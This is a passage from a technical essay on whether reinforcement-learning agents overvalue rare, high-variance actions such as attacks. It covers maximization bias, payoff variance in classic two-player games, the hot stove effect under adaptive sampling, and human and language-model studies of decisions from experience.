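The bias can even favour negotiating over attacking. If negotiating continues the interaction and attacking ends it, only the value of negotiating is learned from later values. The agent then overvalues negotiating, partly because its estimates for the attacks it could still make later are so noisy. If attacking doesn't end the interaction, its value can also store the error, but more slowly when attacks are rare, because the agent updates that value only when it attacks. After a single attack, the only later estimates in that value are the initial ones.

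These calculations use a table with a separate entry for each action in each situation. But a neural network generalises between situations, which creates errors even when payoffs are steady. Van Hasselt and colleagues showed this by fitting curves to the exact values of ten equally good actions at a limited number of points. The highest curve was above the true value almost everywhere, and the errors were larger where the points were further apart. A network may make similar errors in wartime situations if few of them appeared in its training.

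Generalisation can also concentrate the stored error on one kind of action. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) describes a feedback loop in networks that generalise mainly between situations for the same action. A reward for an action raises its estimate in the current situation and in similar ones. If the next situation is similar, the same action is likely to have the highest estimate there, which raises the first estimate again. A successful attack could therefore raise the estimated value of attacking more than that of negotiating, although a successful negotiation could start the same loop for negotiating.

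### Why overestimates can outlast underestimates

Bootstrapping treats errors in the two directions differently. Take one situation and write e(a) for the estimate of action a minus its true value. If b is the best action, then

$$e(b) \;\le\; \max_a \hat q(a) - \max_a q(a) \;\le\; \max_a e(a)$$

The middle term is the error that Q-learning carries back to earlier actions. It can be negative only if the agent underestimates the best action, and then by no more than that underestimate. But an overestimate of any action can make it positive, if the error is large enough to give that action the highest estimated value.

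*Sign-Separated Asymmetric Finite-Time Error Analysis of Q-Learning* (Lee, 2026) uses this to prove separate bounds on how fast the positive and negative errors shrink. It builds on *A Discrete-Time Switching System Analysis of Q-learning* (Lee, Hu and He, 2021), which encloses the error between two simpler systems, one below and one above. Negative errors can be bounded with a single set of equations based on one optimal policy, while the equations for positive errors must allow any action to become the greedy one. The guaranteed rate for positive errors is therefore never faster than for negative errors and can be much slower.

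In one of Lee's examples, two actions both pay 0 and lead back to the same situation, with a discount factor of 0.9. The learner samples one action 90% of the time and the other 10%. It initially undervalues the common action by 20 and overvalues the rare one by 1. With a step size of 0.05 and average updates, the underestimate of 20 disappears after about 70 steps, while the overestimate of 1 takes about 1,400 steps to halve. By then the rare action's overestimate has also raised the estimate for the common action, which is now too high by about 91% as much as the rare action's. If the common action had been the overvalued one, the error would have shrunk nine times as fast.

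The theorem compares upper bounds, so it doesn't show that this happens in general. Lee states that it is "not a universal positive-bias theorem for Q-learning". In a second example in the same paper, positive and negative errors shrink at exactly the same rate. The analysis also assumes the learner samples actions at fixed rates, which leaves out the correction an agent gets from choosing overvalued actions more often.

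## Whether attacks and defections are rarer and more variable than peaceful actions

Premise 3 is that agents have tried aggressive actions only a few times and that the payoffs of those actions vary widely. We can check both claims with arithmetic in simple two-player games. They hold in some games and fail in others, and in at least one game cooperation has the more variable payoffs.

### Payoff variance in four games

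Suppose each player chooses between a peaceful and an aggressive action, and the opponent is aggressive with probability q. Each of the agent's actions then has two possible payoffs, one against a peaceful opponent and one against an aggressive one. Call the difference between them the action's spread. The payoff variance is

$$q(1-q)\times(\text{spread})^2$$

If the opponent's choice doesn't depend on the agent's, the factor q(1 − q) is the same for both actions, so we can compare them by their spreads alone.

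In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn less if both defect than if both cooperate. The donation game is a special case in which a player who cooperates loses c and the other player gains a larger amount b. In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. In Stag Hunt, two hunters must work together to catch a stag, but either can catch a hare alone, so hunting hare counts as defection.

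| Game | Peaceful action: payoff against a peaceful / aggressive opponent | Aggressive action: payoff against a peaceful / aggressive opponent | Spread, peaceful and aggressive | Variance of aggressive action divided by variance of peaceful action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 / 0 | 5 / 1 | 3 and 4 | 1.8 |
| Donation game | b − c / −c | b / 0 | b and b | 1 |
| Chicken | 0 / −1 | 1 / −10 | 1 and 11 | 121 |
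| Stag Hunt | 4 / 0 | 3 / 3 | 4 and 0 | 0 |

These ratios depend partly on the numbers chosen, but their direction doesn't in Chicken and Stag Hunt. In the survey *Learning to Resolve Social Dilemmas*, Fatima, Jennings and Wooldridge (2024) trace the difficulty of such games to greed (the temptation to exploit a peaceful opponent) and fear (of being exploited by an aggressive one). If we measure greed as the gain from switching to the aggressive action against a peaceful opponent, and fear as the gain from doing so against an aggressive opponent, the aggressive action's spread exceeds the peaceful action's by exactly greed minus fear.

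In Chicken, greed is positive and fear is negative, since a driver facing someone who won't swerve does better to swerve. Going straight is therefore always the more variable action. In Stag Hunt the signs are reversed, so cooperation is always more variable. In the Prisoner's Dilemma both are positive, so which action is more variable depends on the payoffs. The version in the table has greed of 2 and fear of 1, so defection is more variable. If an exploited cooperator in that version lost 3 instead of getting 0, cooperation would have more than twice the variance of defection. With payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1, which Fatima and colleagues use as their example, greed and fear are equal, so the two actions have the same variance.

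In Stag Hunt, the argument about conflict implies that agents will cooperate too much. Suppose the partner hunts hare 30% of the time, so that hunting stag is worth 2.8 on average and hunting hare is worth 3. An agent that hunts stag five times succeeds at least four times in 53% of training runs, which puts its estimate of the value of hunting stag above 3. In those runs the estimate averages about 3.45, which is 0.65 too high, and the agent keeps cooperating although hunting hare is worth more.

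Chicken fits the argument much better. With the payoffs in the table, going straight and swerving are both worth −0.1 when opponents go straight 10% of the time. That rate is also the game's mixed equilibrium, the only rate at which two players who both choose at random have no reason to change. If an agent goes straight in 10 of 100 rounds and swerves in the other 90, the estimator variance is about 1.09 for going straight and 0.001 for swerving. Under the formula for two actions with normal errors, going straight then accounts for 99.9% of the expected disappointment.

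But Chicken also has two equilibria in which one player always goes straight and the other always swerves. Each player's opponent is then predictable, so neither action's payoff varies. The same is true in all four games when q is 0 or 1.

A payoff table can also understate the variance of attacking when the outcome of a fight is partly luck. In Hawk–Dove, the biological version of Chicken, two animals contest a resource, and if both attack, they fight until one is injured. The usual table lists only the average result of a fight. Suppose each fighter is equally likely to win the resource, worth 2, or be injured, worth −4, for an average of −1. If half the opponents attack, the payoff variance for attacking is 2.25 when calculated from the table but 6.75 when calculated from the actual outcomes. The variance is 0.25 for a peaceful animal, which splits the resource with other peaceful animals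 and yields to attackers.

### What an agent rarely tries

The sample count can outweigh the difference in spread. Suppose the agent uses plain averages and faces the same mix of opponents whichever action it takes. Its estimate for the aggressive action is then the noisier one only if that action makes up less than a certain share of its tries:

$$\frac{(\text{aggressive spread})^2}{(\text{aggressive spread})^2+(\text{peaceful spread})^2}$$

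The limit is 64% in the Prisoner's Dilemma above, 50% in the donation game and 99% in Chicken. It is zero in Stag Hunt, because hunting hare gives the same payoff whatever the other player does.

Whether defection is rarer than cooperation depends on how an agent is trained. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent whose opponents defect 90% of the time earns 1.4 on average by defecting and 0.3 by cooperating. It will soon defect in nearly every round and so have less data on cooperation than on defection.

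Two agents that learn from each other can end up in very different positions depending on where they start. Goll, Heitzig and Barfuss (2025) showed this in *Deterministic Model of Incremental Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning*, where two Q-learners played the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs above. Each learner cooperated with probability 1/(1 + e^Δ), where Δ is its estimate for defecting minus its estimate for cooperating. After each round it updated only the action it had taken, with a step size of 0.01 and a discount factor of 0.8.

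In one run, the learners began by cooperating 50% and 48% of the time. Within a few hundred rounds, one of them had almost stopped cooperating. Its estimate of the value of defecting quickly approached the correct value, given its opponent's behaviour, of about 10.4. The correct value of cooperating was about 9.1, but the learner's estimate stayed well below that because it so rarely cooperated. If both estimates had been correct, it would have cooperated about a fifth of the time. This phase lasted about 70,000 rounds.

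In another run, learners that began by cooperating 90% and 70% of the time went on to cooperate almost constantly for about two million rounds. Defection was the rare action, and its estimated value was too low. Under these learners' rule, an agent whose estimate for defecting is 10 below that for cooperating defects about once in 22,000 rounds, so the low estimate takes extremely long to correct. Goll and colleagues show that the cooperation is not a true equilibrium and eventually breaks down.

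They attribute the long phases to the unequal update rates. In earlier mathematical models, learners updated both estimates every round and settled down within a few hundred rounds. A model that updates each estimate only as often as the learner takes the corresponding action reproduces the long phases.

In both runs, the rarely updated estimate stayed too low, whether it was for cooperating or defecting, because the estimates started near zero, far below the values they later reached. Neither run therefore supports the idea that rare actions are overvalued. These long phases did not occur when the estimates started around 25, the highest value possible in this game.

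When the learners ignored later rewards altogether, they settled at cooperating in about 23% of rounds and defecting in about 77%, wherever they started. That defection rate is above the 64% limit. If they had used plain averages, their estimates for cooperation would have had nearly twice the variance of their estimates for defection. In this game, the peaceful action can be both rarer and less reliably estimated than defection.

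### Rare disasters and rare windfalls

An action that usually gains a little but occasionally loses a lot can have the same variance as one that usually loses a little but occasionally gains a lot. Agents with little experience tend to make opposite mistakes about the two.

Suppose an attack gains 2 in 95% of cases and loses 50 in the other 5%, for an average of −0.6. Many agents have each attacked ten times on a fixed schedule, and they know that negotiating is worth 0. About 60% of them have never had a loss, because 0.95¹⁰ is about 0.60. They value attacking at 2 and prefer it. The others have had at least one loss, so their average is −3.2 or lower and they negotiate.

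With normal errors, the chance of choosing the worse of two actions is at most 50%, but with skewed payoffs it can be higher. The share of agents that prefer attacking also doesn't change steadily with experience. After 25 attacks it would be 28%. After 27 it would be 61%, because an agent's average payoff can then be positive even if one attack was a disaster. After 100 it would be 26%.

With the signs reversed, the attack loses 2 in 95% of cases and gains 50 in the other 5%. Its true value is then 0.6, which is better than negotiating. The same 60% of agents have seen ten losses and no gains, so they value attacking at −2 and negotiate instead.

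Both versions have the same payoff variance (about 128), maximization bias (about 1.2) and expected disappointment (about 1.6), so these measures can't explain why most agents wrongly attack in one case and wrongly negotiate in the other. The explanation is small-sample error, as ten tries usually don't include an event that happens once in twenty. An agent would make the same error even if it had no alternative to compare with the attack. The estimates are still right on average across all agents, since those that have seen a disaster are far too pessimistic, but most agents are wrong in the same direction.

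Selection adds a separate error. If the agents that preferred the bad attack tried it ten more times, their new results would average −0.6 overall, well below the 2 they expected. But about 60% of these agents would again see no disaster and would keep their mistaken belief.

In the four games, rare disasters come from meeting rare aggressive opponents. An agent that has never met such an opponent overvalues each of its actions by q times that action's spread. If 5% of opponents are aggressive, the error in Chicken is 0.55 for going straight and 0.05 for swerving. In the Prisoner's Dilemma it is 0.20 for defecting and 0.15 for cooperating, so most of the error cancels when the agent compares the two actions. In Stag Hunt, the agent overvalues only cooperation. Inexperience in a mostly peaceful population therefore favours aggression strongly in Chicken, slightly in this Prisoner's Dilemma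 and not at all in Stag Hunt.

### Decisions from experience

Psychologists have studied the same error in people through experiments on *decisions from experience*, in which people learn what the options pay by trying them instead of reading a description. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, gave 100 students choices between simple gambles. Half read the payoffs and probabilities. The other half could draw from each gamble as often as they liked, without winning or losing money, before making one choice for real money.

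In one problem, participants could lose 3 points for certain or take a 10% chance of losing 32, which was slightly worse on average. Of those who had read the description, 36% took the gamble, compared with 72% of those who had sampled outcomes. In another problem, they could gain 3 points for certain or take a 10% chance of winning 32, which was slightly better on average. This time 48% of the readers took the gamble, but only 20% of the samplers did.

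The students typically drew only about seven times from each option. Across all the problems, 78% saw the rare event less often than its probability implied, and 18 of 25 never saw the win of 32. Such a result is expected from small samples. Hertwig and colleagues calculate that if 1,000 people each draw 20 times from a gamble in which an event has a 10% chance, 392 will see the event less than twice and 323 will see it more than twice.

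Fox and Hadar (2006) reanalysed these data in *"Decisions from experience" = sampling error + prospect theory*. When they replaced the true probabilities with the frequencies each student had seen, most choices fitted prospect theory, the standard account of how people weigh described risks. In a replication, 46 students recalled the frequencies they had seen quite accurately. Fox and Hadar concluded that sampling error explained almost the whole effect. If they are right, the students resemble the agents above, which average their results correctly but have an unrepresentative sample.

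Barron and Ursino (2013) argue in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions* that sampling error doesn't fully explain why people underweight rare events. An experiment by Teodorescu and Erev (2013), in *On the Decision to Explore New Alternatives*, also suggests that people can neglect rare events they have seen. Twenty students chose among 144 unmarked keys, and only the first press of each key had a nonzero payoff. In one condition, a new key gained 1 with probability 0.9 and lost 10 otherwise, so trying new keys lost on average. In the other, a new key lost 1 with probability 0.9 and gained 10 otherwise, so trying new keys gained on average. In the last 20 of 100 trials, students tried new keys 69% of the time in the first condition and 31% in the second.

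The bad gamble has the same payoffs as going straight in Chicken when 10% of opponents go straight. By then the students had lost an average of 0.32 per new key, so they already had evidence that it was a bad bet. Teodorescu and Erev explain this with a model in which people choose by recalling a few past results (between one and eight in the best-fitting version), so someone who has seen several disasters can still choose as if there had been none.

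Horowitz and Plonsky (2025) used the same payoffs in *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*. People and two small language models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, chose 100 times between a gamble and a guaranteed 0. They saw both payoffs after each choice, so they could learn about the gamble even when they avoided it.

| Who chose | Took the bad gamble (usually +1, rarely −10) | Took the good gamble (usually −1, rarely +10) |
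|---|---|---|
| People choosing new keys, last 20 trials (Teodorescu and Erev) | 69% | 31% |
| People with full feedback (Horowitz and Plonsky) | 71% | 28% |
| Language models with full feedback (Horowitz and Plonsky) | 74–90% | 14–49% |
| Anyone who knew the averages and maximised them | 0% | 100% |

Nearly everyone who watches 100 rounds sees the rare event several times, so missing information can't explain these results. For the bad gamble, 81–98% of the models' choices matched the rule of picking whichever option paid best in the previous round. This rule uses a sample of one, and an agent that always followed it would take the bad gamble about 90% of the time.

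An agent's error therefore depends on how many results its estimate effectively uses, which can be far fewer than it has seen. This is true of any Q-learner with a constant step size, because old results fade from its estimates. For the attack that gains 2 or loses 50, with a step size of 0.1, a loss lowers the estimate by about 5, but roughly ten attacks without another loss bring it back above zero. However long the agent trains, it will keep returning to a positive estimate of attacking.

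A learner's risk-taking also depends on how it combines its results. In *How sampling strategies shape experience-based risky choice*, Hof, Zilker and Pachur (2025) simulated learners that sample two options until the evidence for one of them reaches a threshold. Some learners counted how many rounds each option had won, while others added up the payoffs. Those that counted rounds took too many risks when the rare outcome was bad and too few when it was good, because losing a round by 50 counts no more than losing it by 1. Rare outcomes had almost no effect on risk-taking in the learners that added up payoffs.

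Q-learning uses the size of each payoff, so in this respect it is more like adding up payoffs than counting them. But the rare outcomes in these simulations had probabilities of 10% to 20%, and the learners could keep sampling until they had enough evidence. An agent that stops after ten attacks may not have seen a disaster that happens once in twenty attacks.

Newer language models also make better use of the results they have. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) showed 20 models either a description of two gambles or a history of 20 or 100 outcomes from each. Conversational models such as GPT-4.1 chose very differently in the two cases, while leading reasoning models such as GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 stayed close to maximising the expected payoff in both. The bias that Horowitz and Plonsky found in smaller models may have largely disappeared in these reasoning models.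 But even an agent that reasons carefully about a history can't infer a disaster missing from it, unless it already has some reason to expect one.

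## Why learners often undervalue what they rarely try

In most of the examples so far, the agent attacked a set number of times, whatever the results. Most learners instead try an action more often when its past results look good and less often when they look bad, which is called *adaptive sampling*. This leads to the strongest objection to the argument about conflict, which is that an agent that overvalues attacking will attack again and correct its error, while one that undervalues attacking will stop and leave its error uncorrected.

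Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this the *hot stove effect*, after Mark Twain's cat, which sits on a hot stove lid once and then avoids cold ones too. They argued that people and organisations can seem averse to risk and change without having any such preference, because repeating whatever has worked is enough to create a bias against risky or new alternatives. According to premise 3, attacks are both, so the properties that were supposed to make an agent overvalue attacks could instead make it undervalue them.

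### Denrell's two-stage formula

Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, calculates the size of the effect in a simple model. An agent tries an action k times and averages the payoffs, which are normally distributed with true mean 0 and standard deviation σ. If the average is above a threshold c, the agent tries the action h more times; otherwise, it tries only l more times. Its final estimate is the plain average of all the payoffs.

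The early results make up a share k/(k + h) of the final average after a good start, and k/(k + l) after a bad one. If h is larger than l, new data dilute a good start more than a bad one. Averaged over all runs, with the other runs counted as zero, the good starts add (σ/√k)·φ(c√k/σ) to the early average, where φ is the standard normal density. The bad starts subtract the same amount, because the early average is unbiased. Applying the two weights gives the mean error of the final estimate:

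$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt k}\,\varphi\!\left(\frac{c\sqrt k}{\sigma}\right)\left[\frac{k}{k+h}-\frac{k}{k+l}\right] \;=\; -\,\frac{\sigma\sqrt{k}\,(h-l)}{\sqrt{2\pi}\,(k+l)(k+h)}\;e^{-c^2k/2\sigma^2}$$

In Denrell's example, the agent tries the action twice, then ten more times if the average payoff is positive and once more if it isn't. The mean error in the agent's estimate is −0.141 when the payoffs' standard deviation is 1 and −0.705 when it is 5. In both cases, about 58% of agents underestimate the action's value. Higher payoff variance therefore enlarges this negative bias, just as it enlarges the overestimate of an action when it is chosen. We can't tell which error will be larger just from knowing that attacks have erratic payoffs.

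The agent in this example never gives up on the action completely. Denrell proves that the average is too low for any payoff distribution, provided that a better start always leads to more tries afterwards. If a better start leads to fewer tries, the average is too high. A trainer who gives extra practice to whichever manoeuvre is going badly would therefore produce overestimates.

The bias is largest when the threshold equals the true value, and it shrinks as the gap between them grows, because luck then rarely changes what the agent does next. *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (Nie, Tian and colleagues, 2018) gives a similar explanation for its simulations, in which an option's bias depended on how closely it competed with the others.

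### Four attacks, then 96 more or none

Suppose the agent from the earlier example, which has attacked four times with payoffs that have a standard deviation of 5, knows that negotiating is worth exactly 0. The true value of attacking is also 0, but the agent doesn't know this. If its four attacks average above 0, it attacks 96 more times; otherwise, it never attacks again.

As before, the lucky half of the agents value attacking at 1.99 on average after four tries, and the unlucky half at −1.99. For the lucky agents, the 96 new results average 0 and the first four make up only 4% of the total, so their estimates fall to 0.08 on average. The unlucky agents get no new results and stay at −1.99. The mean over all agents is about −0.96, which matches Denrell's formula for k = 4, h = 96, l = 0 and c = 0.

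| First four attacks | Final estimate | Share of agents | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average below 0 | Unchanged, since the agent stops attacking | 50% | −1.99 |
| Average above 0 | Below 0 after 100 attacks | 22% | −0.37 |
| Average above 0 | Above 0 after 100 attacks | 28% | +0.42 |
| All agents | | 100% | −0.96 |

After four attacks, half the agents preferred attacking. By the end only 28% do, although attacking is exactly as good as negotiating.

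The objection is even stronger when the true values differ. If attacking is worth 2 less than negotiating, about 21% of agents still prefer it after four tries, but almost none do after 96 more. If attacking is worth 2 more, 21% of agents reject it after four tries and never discover their mistake. The mean error is −0.70 in both cases. If learning continues for long enough, nearly all the lasting mistakes are failures to attack when attacking was better.

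When attacking was the worse option, however, the agents that overvalued it made 96 bad attacks before correcting their estimates. An agent that reconsidered after every attack would usually stop much sooner.

### Other ways of updating

Denrell proves the same result for learners that use a constant step size instead of a plain average and whose estimate starts at the true value. In the example above, a step size of 0.1 gives a mean error of −0.35, and a step size of 0.5 gives −1.15. With the smaller step size, a few lost fights lower the estimate less, so the unlucky agents give up with a smaller underestimate. This agrees with Denrell and March, who found that slower or less precise learning makes risky and new activities more likely, but they add that it also keeps the learner longer with alternatives that really are poor.

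The effect does not require a naive learner. Denrell also considers a Bayesian learner, who knows how true values vary across actions and gives small samples less weight. Such learners are right on average, but most end up too pessimistic. In one simulation, the true values were equally likely to be positive or negative, and the learners followed the same scheme of two tries and then ten or one. When the payoff variance was five times the variance of the true values, 57.7% finished with a negative belief. The pessimists had less data, so their beliefs were less extreme than the optimists', which kept the average belief correct. The review chapter *The Hot Stove Effect* (2023) also explains why even a rational algorithm can have this bias.

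### Why ε-greedy learners come to avoid risk

Unlike the two-stage agent, which decides only once about further tries, an ε-greedy learner decides again every round. In *Risk Preferences of Learning Algorithms*, Haupt and Narayanan (2022) prove that, under certain conditions, the probability that such a learner chooses a riskless action approaches one, even if a risky action has the same expected value. They call this risk aversion "emergent" because nobody designed the algorithm to avoid risk.

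The theorem assumes that one action always gives the same reward and that no other action is worth more. The other actions' rewards must be continuous and symmetric. The agent estimates values with plain averages, and its exploration rate ε must fall to zero slowly enough that the sum of the rates over all rounds is infinite, which means the agent never stops exploring altogether.

*Algorithmic Risk Aversion and Recommendation-Mediated Demand* (Haupt and Narayanan, 2026) restates the proof, which follows the running total of the risky action's payoffs. Suppose negotiating always pays 0 and attacking is also worth 0 on average. The agent then prefers attacking whenever its total from attacks is above 0. Each attack moves the total up or down at random, so the total is a random walk. When the total is above 0, the agent attacks in nearly every round, so the total changes quickly. When it is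 below 0, the agent attacks only when it explores, so the total hardly moves. A positive total therefore soon falls back to 0, while a negative one can last for a very long time.

Continued exploration keeps the total from getting stuck permanently. But as the total moves further from 0, the time since it last crossed 0 tends to grow. The agent prefers attacking now only if the total has stayed positive through a long run of attacks. The probability that a random walk of this kind stays positive for n steps is about 1/√(πn). This probability is 27% after four attacks and 5.6% after 100. With a standard deviation of 5, the few agents still attacking after 100 straight attacks overvalue attacking by about 0.6 on average.

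If ε stays constant, most agents end up preferring safety, but not all. With ε = 0.02, as in the opening example, an agent attacks in 99% of rounds when its total is above 0 and in 1% when it is below. A random walk typically covers a distance proportional to the square root of its number of steps, so positive totals are about √99, or ten, times as large as negative ones. Since the average reward from attacking is 0, the totals of many agents must also average 0, so negative totals must be ten times as common. In the long run, only about one agent in eleven prefers attacking.

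The theorem applies to actions with equal expected payoffs. If the risky action is truly better, Haupt and Narayanan's learner eventually learns this, but it can take a very long time. In one of their simulations, the learner at first avoided a better action whose payoffs ranged from −1 to 1.2, choosing a safe action that yielded 0. Their simulations of ε-greedy used an exploration rate of 1/t in round t. At that rate, an agent with two actions that prefers negotiating makes only about seven exploratory attacks in its first million rounds. The learner still avoided risk, but not completely, in simulations that relaxed the theorem's conditions by letting the safe action's payoffs vary or making the risky action's payoffs asymmetric.

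Haupt and Narayanan also tested giving more weight to payoffs from actions the agent was unlikely to choose. Dividing each payoff by the square root of the probability of choosing the action removed the preference for safety, provided there were only two actions and the agent explored enough. Dividing by the probability itself, which is the usual way to remove bias from the estimate, made the agent seek risk in simulations. An agent with unbiased estimates can therefore still make biased choices.

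### A trained agent that preferred the noisy route

Some learners do not avoid noise. In *A study of first-passage time minimization via Q-learning in heated gridworlds*, Larchenko, Osinenko and colleagues (2021) trained Q-learners to cross a ten-by-ten grid. The grid had two routes, each with a shortest path of 18 steps. On one route, random extra moves pushed the agent around and made the trip longer on average.

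The results depended on the step size. At about 0.09, nearly all the agents that reached the goal took the noisy route. Above 0.4, most took the quiet one after 300,000 time steps. This agrees in direction with Denrell and March's point about slow learning, but the slow learners here went further and preferred the noisy route even though it was worse. At the highest noise level and a step size of 0.1, the agents needed about 5 million time steps to switch to the quiet route.

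Larchenko and colleagues suggest that the random moves worked as extra exploration. In this grid, noise changed where the agent went as well as what it earned. An attack with an uncertain outcome could have a similar effect if it led the agent into many different situations, but not if it only produced a random payoff. The experiment shows that a trained agent can favour a noisy option for a long time, but not that erratic payoffs alone would cause this.

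Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) found in *Semantic Bandits* that negative rewards make language-model agents explore substantially more than equivalent positive rewards. In a game where every action carries some penalty, such an agent might return to attacks it had given up, which would weaken the hot stove effect.

### When cooperation is the undervalued action

The objection weakens the argument about conflict only if attacking is the risky choice. In Stag Hunt, cooperation is the risky choice, so the hot stove effect makes agents less cooperative.

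Suppose the partner hunts stag 75% of the time, whatever the agent does. Hunting stag then pays 4 or 0 and is worth 3 on average, the same as hunting hare. The agent hunts stag five times and continues for another 95 rounds only if its average payoff is above 3. In 37% of runs the average falls short, so the agent switches to hare for good and keeps valuing stag at 2.14 on average. In the other runs its estimate settles near 3. Averaged over all runs, the agent undervalues hunting stag by 0.30.

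People can undervalue trust in a similar way. Someone who trusts a stranger and gets cheated may stop trusting strangers, and then has no chance to meet the honest ones. Denrell notes that researchers have used the hot stove effect to explain why people underestimate how trustworthy others are, and *The Hot Stove Effect* reviews similar studies of mistrust. People who undervalue trust because they rarely try it defect more.

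In Chicken, this undervaluation favors peace, because going straight has more variable results than swerving. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, whether it favors peace depends on the payoffs and on what the opponents do. Learners undervalue whichever action has erratic results and is easy to stop trying, and this can be the peaceful one.

### Sampling, stopping and choosing

The hot stove effect is compatible with the earlier result that an agent overvalues the action it chooses, as a small example shows. Two actions each pay 1 or 0 with equal probability, so both are worth 0.5. The agent tries each once, then gives a third try to the one that did better, or to the first action if they tied. Averaged over the eight equally likely sequences of results, the agent's estimate is 0.44 for each action, but the higher of its two estimates averages 0.69.

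The set-up of this example and the figure of 0.44 come from Nie and colleagues, who proved a general version of the negative bias. They assume that a higher average for an action never makes the agent less likely to try it. With more than two actions, they also assume that when the agent passes over an action, that action's results don't affect which of the others it picks. Under these conditions, no action's average is biased upward at any round fixed in advance. Greedy and ε-greedy learners meet the conditions, as do several more sophisticated algorithms. In the simulations, a greedy learner's bias for the best action levelled off instead of shrinking to zero, because in some runs the learner got stuck with a worse action.

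Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, call the message of Nie and colleagues' paper "misleading for practitioners". They accept the proof but point out that it applies only to an action and a round chosen without looking at the data. In practice, people often stop an experiment because of its results and then report the average for the action that did best. A reader who knew only the theorem might think that this average was, if anything, too low, when it could well be too high.

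Shin and colleagues separate three ways in which results can influence an estimate:

- *Sampling* is optimistic if a better result from an action leads the agent to try it more often. This biases the action's average downwards.
- *Stopping* is optimistic if a better result ends the experiment sooner. This biases the average upwards.
- *Choosing* is optimistic if a better result makes it more likely that the agent picks the action at the end. This also biases the average upwards.

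These signs hold when only one of the three depends on the results. When several do, the net bias can go either way.

For a single action, the bias has a simple formula. Let A be the average of its payoffs, N the number of tries and μ its true value. Both A and N vary from run to run, and the total payoff is A × N. Each new try adds μ on average, however the agent decided to make it, so the expected total is μ·E[N]. The covariance of A and N is therefore μ·E[N] − E[A]·E[N], and dividing by E[N] gives

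$$E[A]-\mu \;=\; -\,\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(A,N)}{E[N]}$$

The bias is negative if the agent has tried the action more often in the runs where the action's average is high. In the example with four attacks and then 96 or none, the agent makes 100 attacks in half the runs and 4 in the other half, or 52 on average. The covariance between the number of attacks and their average is about 49.8, so the bias is −49.8/52, which is again −0.96.

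The same formula explains why optimistic stopping has the opposite effect. Suppose the agent from the opening example, which gains 10 when it wins a fight and loses 6 when it doesn't, alternates between negotiating and attacking until its first win and then stops. An agent that wins its first attack stops with a perfect record, while one that loses several times first stops with more attacks and a lower average. The covariance between the average and the count is therefore negative, and the bias is positive. Shin and colleagues show that with a true win rate of 50%, the recorded win rate averages about 69%. The agent would value attacking at 5.1 on average, although its true value is 2. A developer who ended training at the first successful attack would produce this error even if the agent never compared attacking with other actions.

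Optimistic choosing changes which runs we count rather than how many tries each run contains. The average error of −0.96 covers all agents. Among the 28% that still prefer attacking, the error is +0.42, which is their overestimate when attacking is chosen. Among the 72% that end up preferring to negotiate, it is −1.50.

Shin and colleagues proved that the effect of selection outweighs that of sampling in lil'UCB, an algorithm that combines all three influences. It searches for the best of several actions, stops once it has tried one far more often than all the others together, and reports that one. Its sampling pushes the averages down, but the reported action's average is still too high on average over repeated runs.

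*On Conditional Versus Marginal Bias in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Shin, Rinaldo and Ramdas, 2020) shows that the average reward observed for a single action can be biased both downwards and upwards, depending on which runs are counted. The paper studies sequential halving, a method that tries all remaining actions equally often in each round, drops the worse half and repeats until one is left. Every action's average is biased downwards over all runs and over the runs in which the method drops the action, but upwards over the runs in which the action wins.

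An agent can therefore undervalue attacking on average and still overvalue it whenever it chooses to attack. Premise 1 still holds despite the hot stove effect, but the conclusion about behaviour is weaker, because fewer agents keep attacking and those that do have smaller errors. How much aggression the overestimate causes depends on how many further attacks the agent learns from, and with a frozen policy or a fixed data set it learns from none.

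## When the overestimate survives in trained agents

When an agent overvalues attacking, the results of its attacks can reveal the error. Under Premise 4, the agent acts on the error before further experience corrects it. Whether this happens depends on whether new results still update the estimate, and how quickly.

### Learning in use and frozen policies

In 5 cases out of 16, the agent with 396 negotiations and four attacks on record has won at least three of the attacks, so it prefers to attack. If it keeps learning by plain averages and values negotiating at exactly 3, it continues to attack as long as its total payoff from attacks, minus 3 for each attack, is above zero.

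The total is 12 after three wins and a loss, and 28 after four wins. Each win then adds 7 and each loss subtracts 9, so the total falls by 1 per attack on average. The last attack before the agent returns to negotiating leaves the total at most 8 below zero. The agent therefore makes an average of between 12 and 20 more attacks if it starts at 12, and between 28 and 36 if it starts at 28.

Each of these attacks loses 1 unit of reward on average, because negotiating yields 3 and attacking yields 2. The overestimate doesn't last in this learner, but the agent loses reward while correcting it. The number of attacks also varies a lot. A quarter of the agents that start at 12 lose their next two fights and then stop attacking.

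Agents with a frozen policy never make this correction, so they lose 1 in every round. The number of agents affected depends on when training stops. In the earlier example, where agents attack 96 more times after a good start and never again after a bad one, freezing them after four attacks would leave half of them preferring to attack, compared with 28% at the end.

Continued learning corrects overestimates less reliably when values come from bootstrapping, because a new result supplies only the reward in the update target and the rest is still an estimate. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that in most training runs of DQN (Q-learning with a neural network) across 57 Atari video games, the values rose by more than 10% and then recovered. If training stopped during such a spike, the agent would keep the inflated values, but its choices would change only if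 some actions' values had risen more than others. Methods that never maximise over value estimates, such as those that adjust action probabilities directly from the rewards received, avoid this bootstrapped source of overestimation.

### Learning from a fixed record

In *fixed-data learning*, also called offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a recorded data set and can't try actions itself. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends it for cases where exploration is expensive, dangerous, slow or ethically impossible. Outside games, trying most attacks would meet at least one of these conditions.

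More training doesn't help such an agent, because averaging the same four attacks a thousand times gives the same result. A positive error therefore lasts through both training and use. A neural network can also assign values to actions that aren't in the record, which adds a source of error that the agent with four attacks didn't have.

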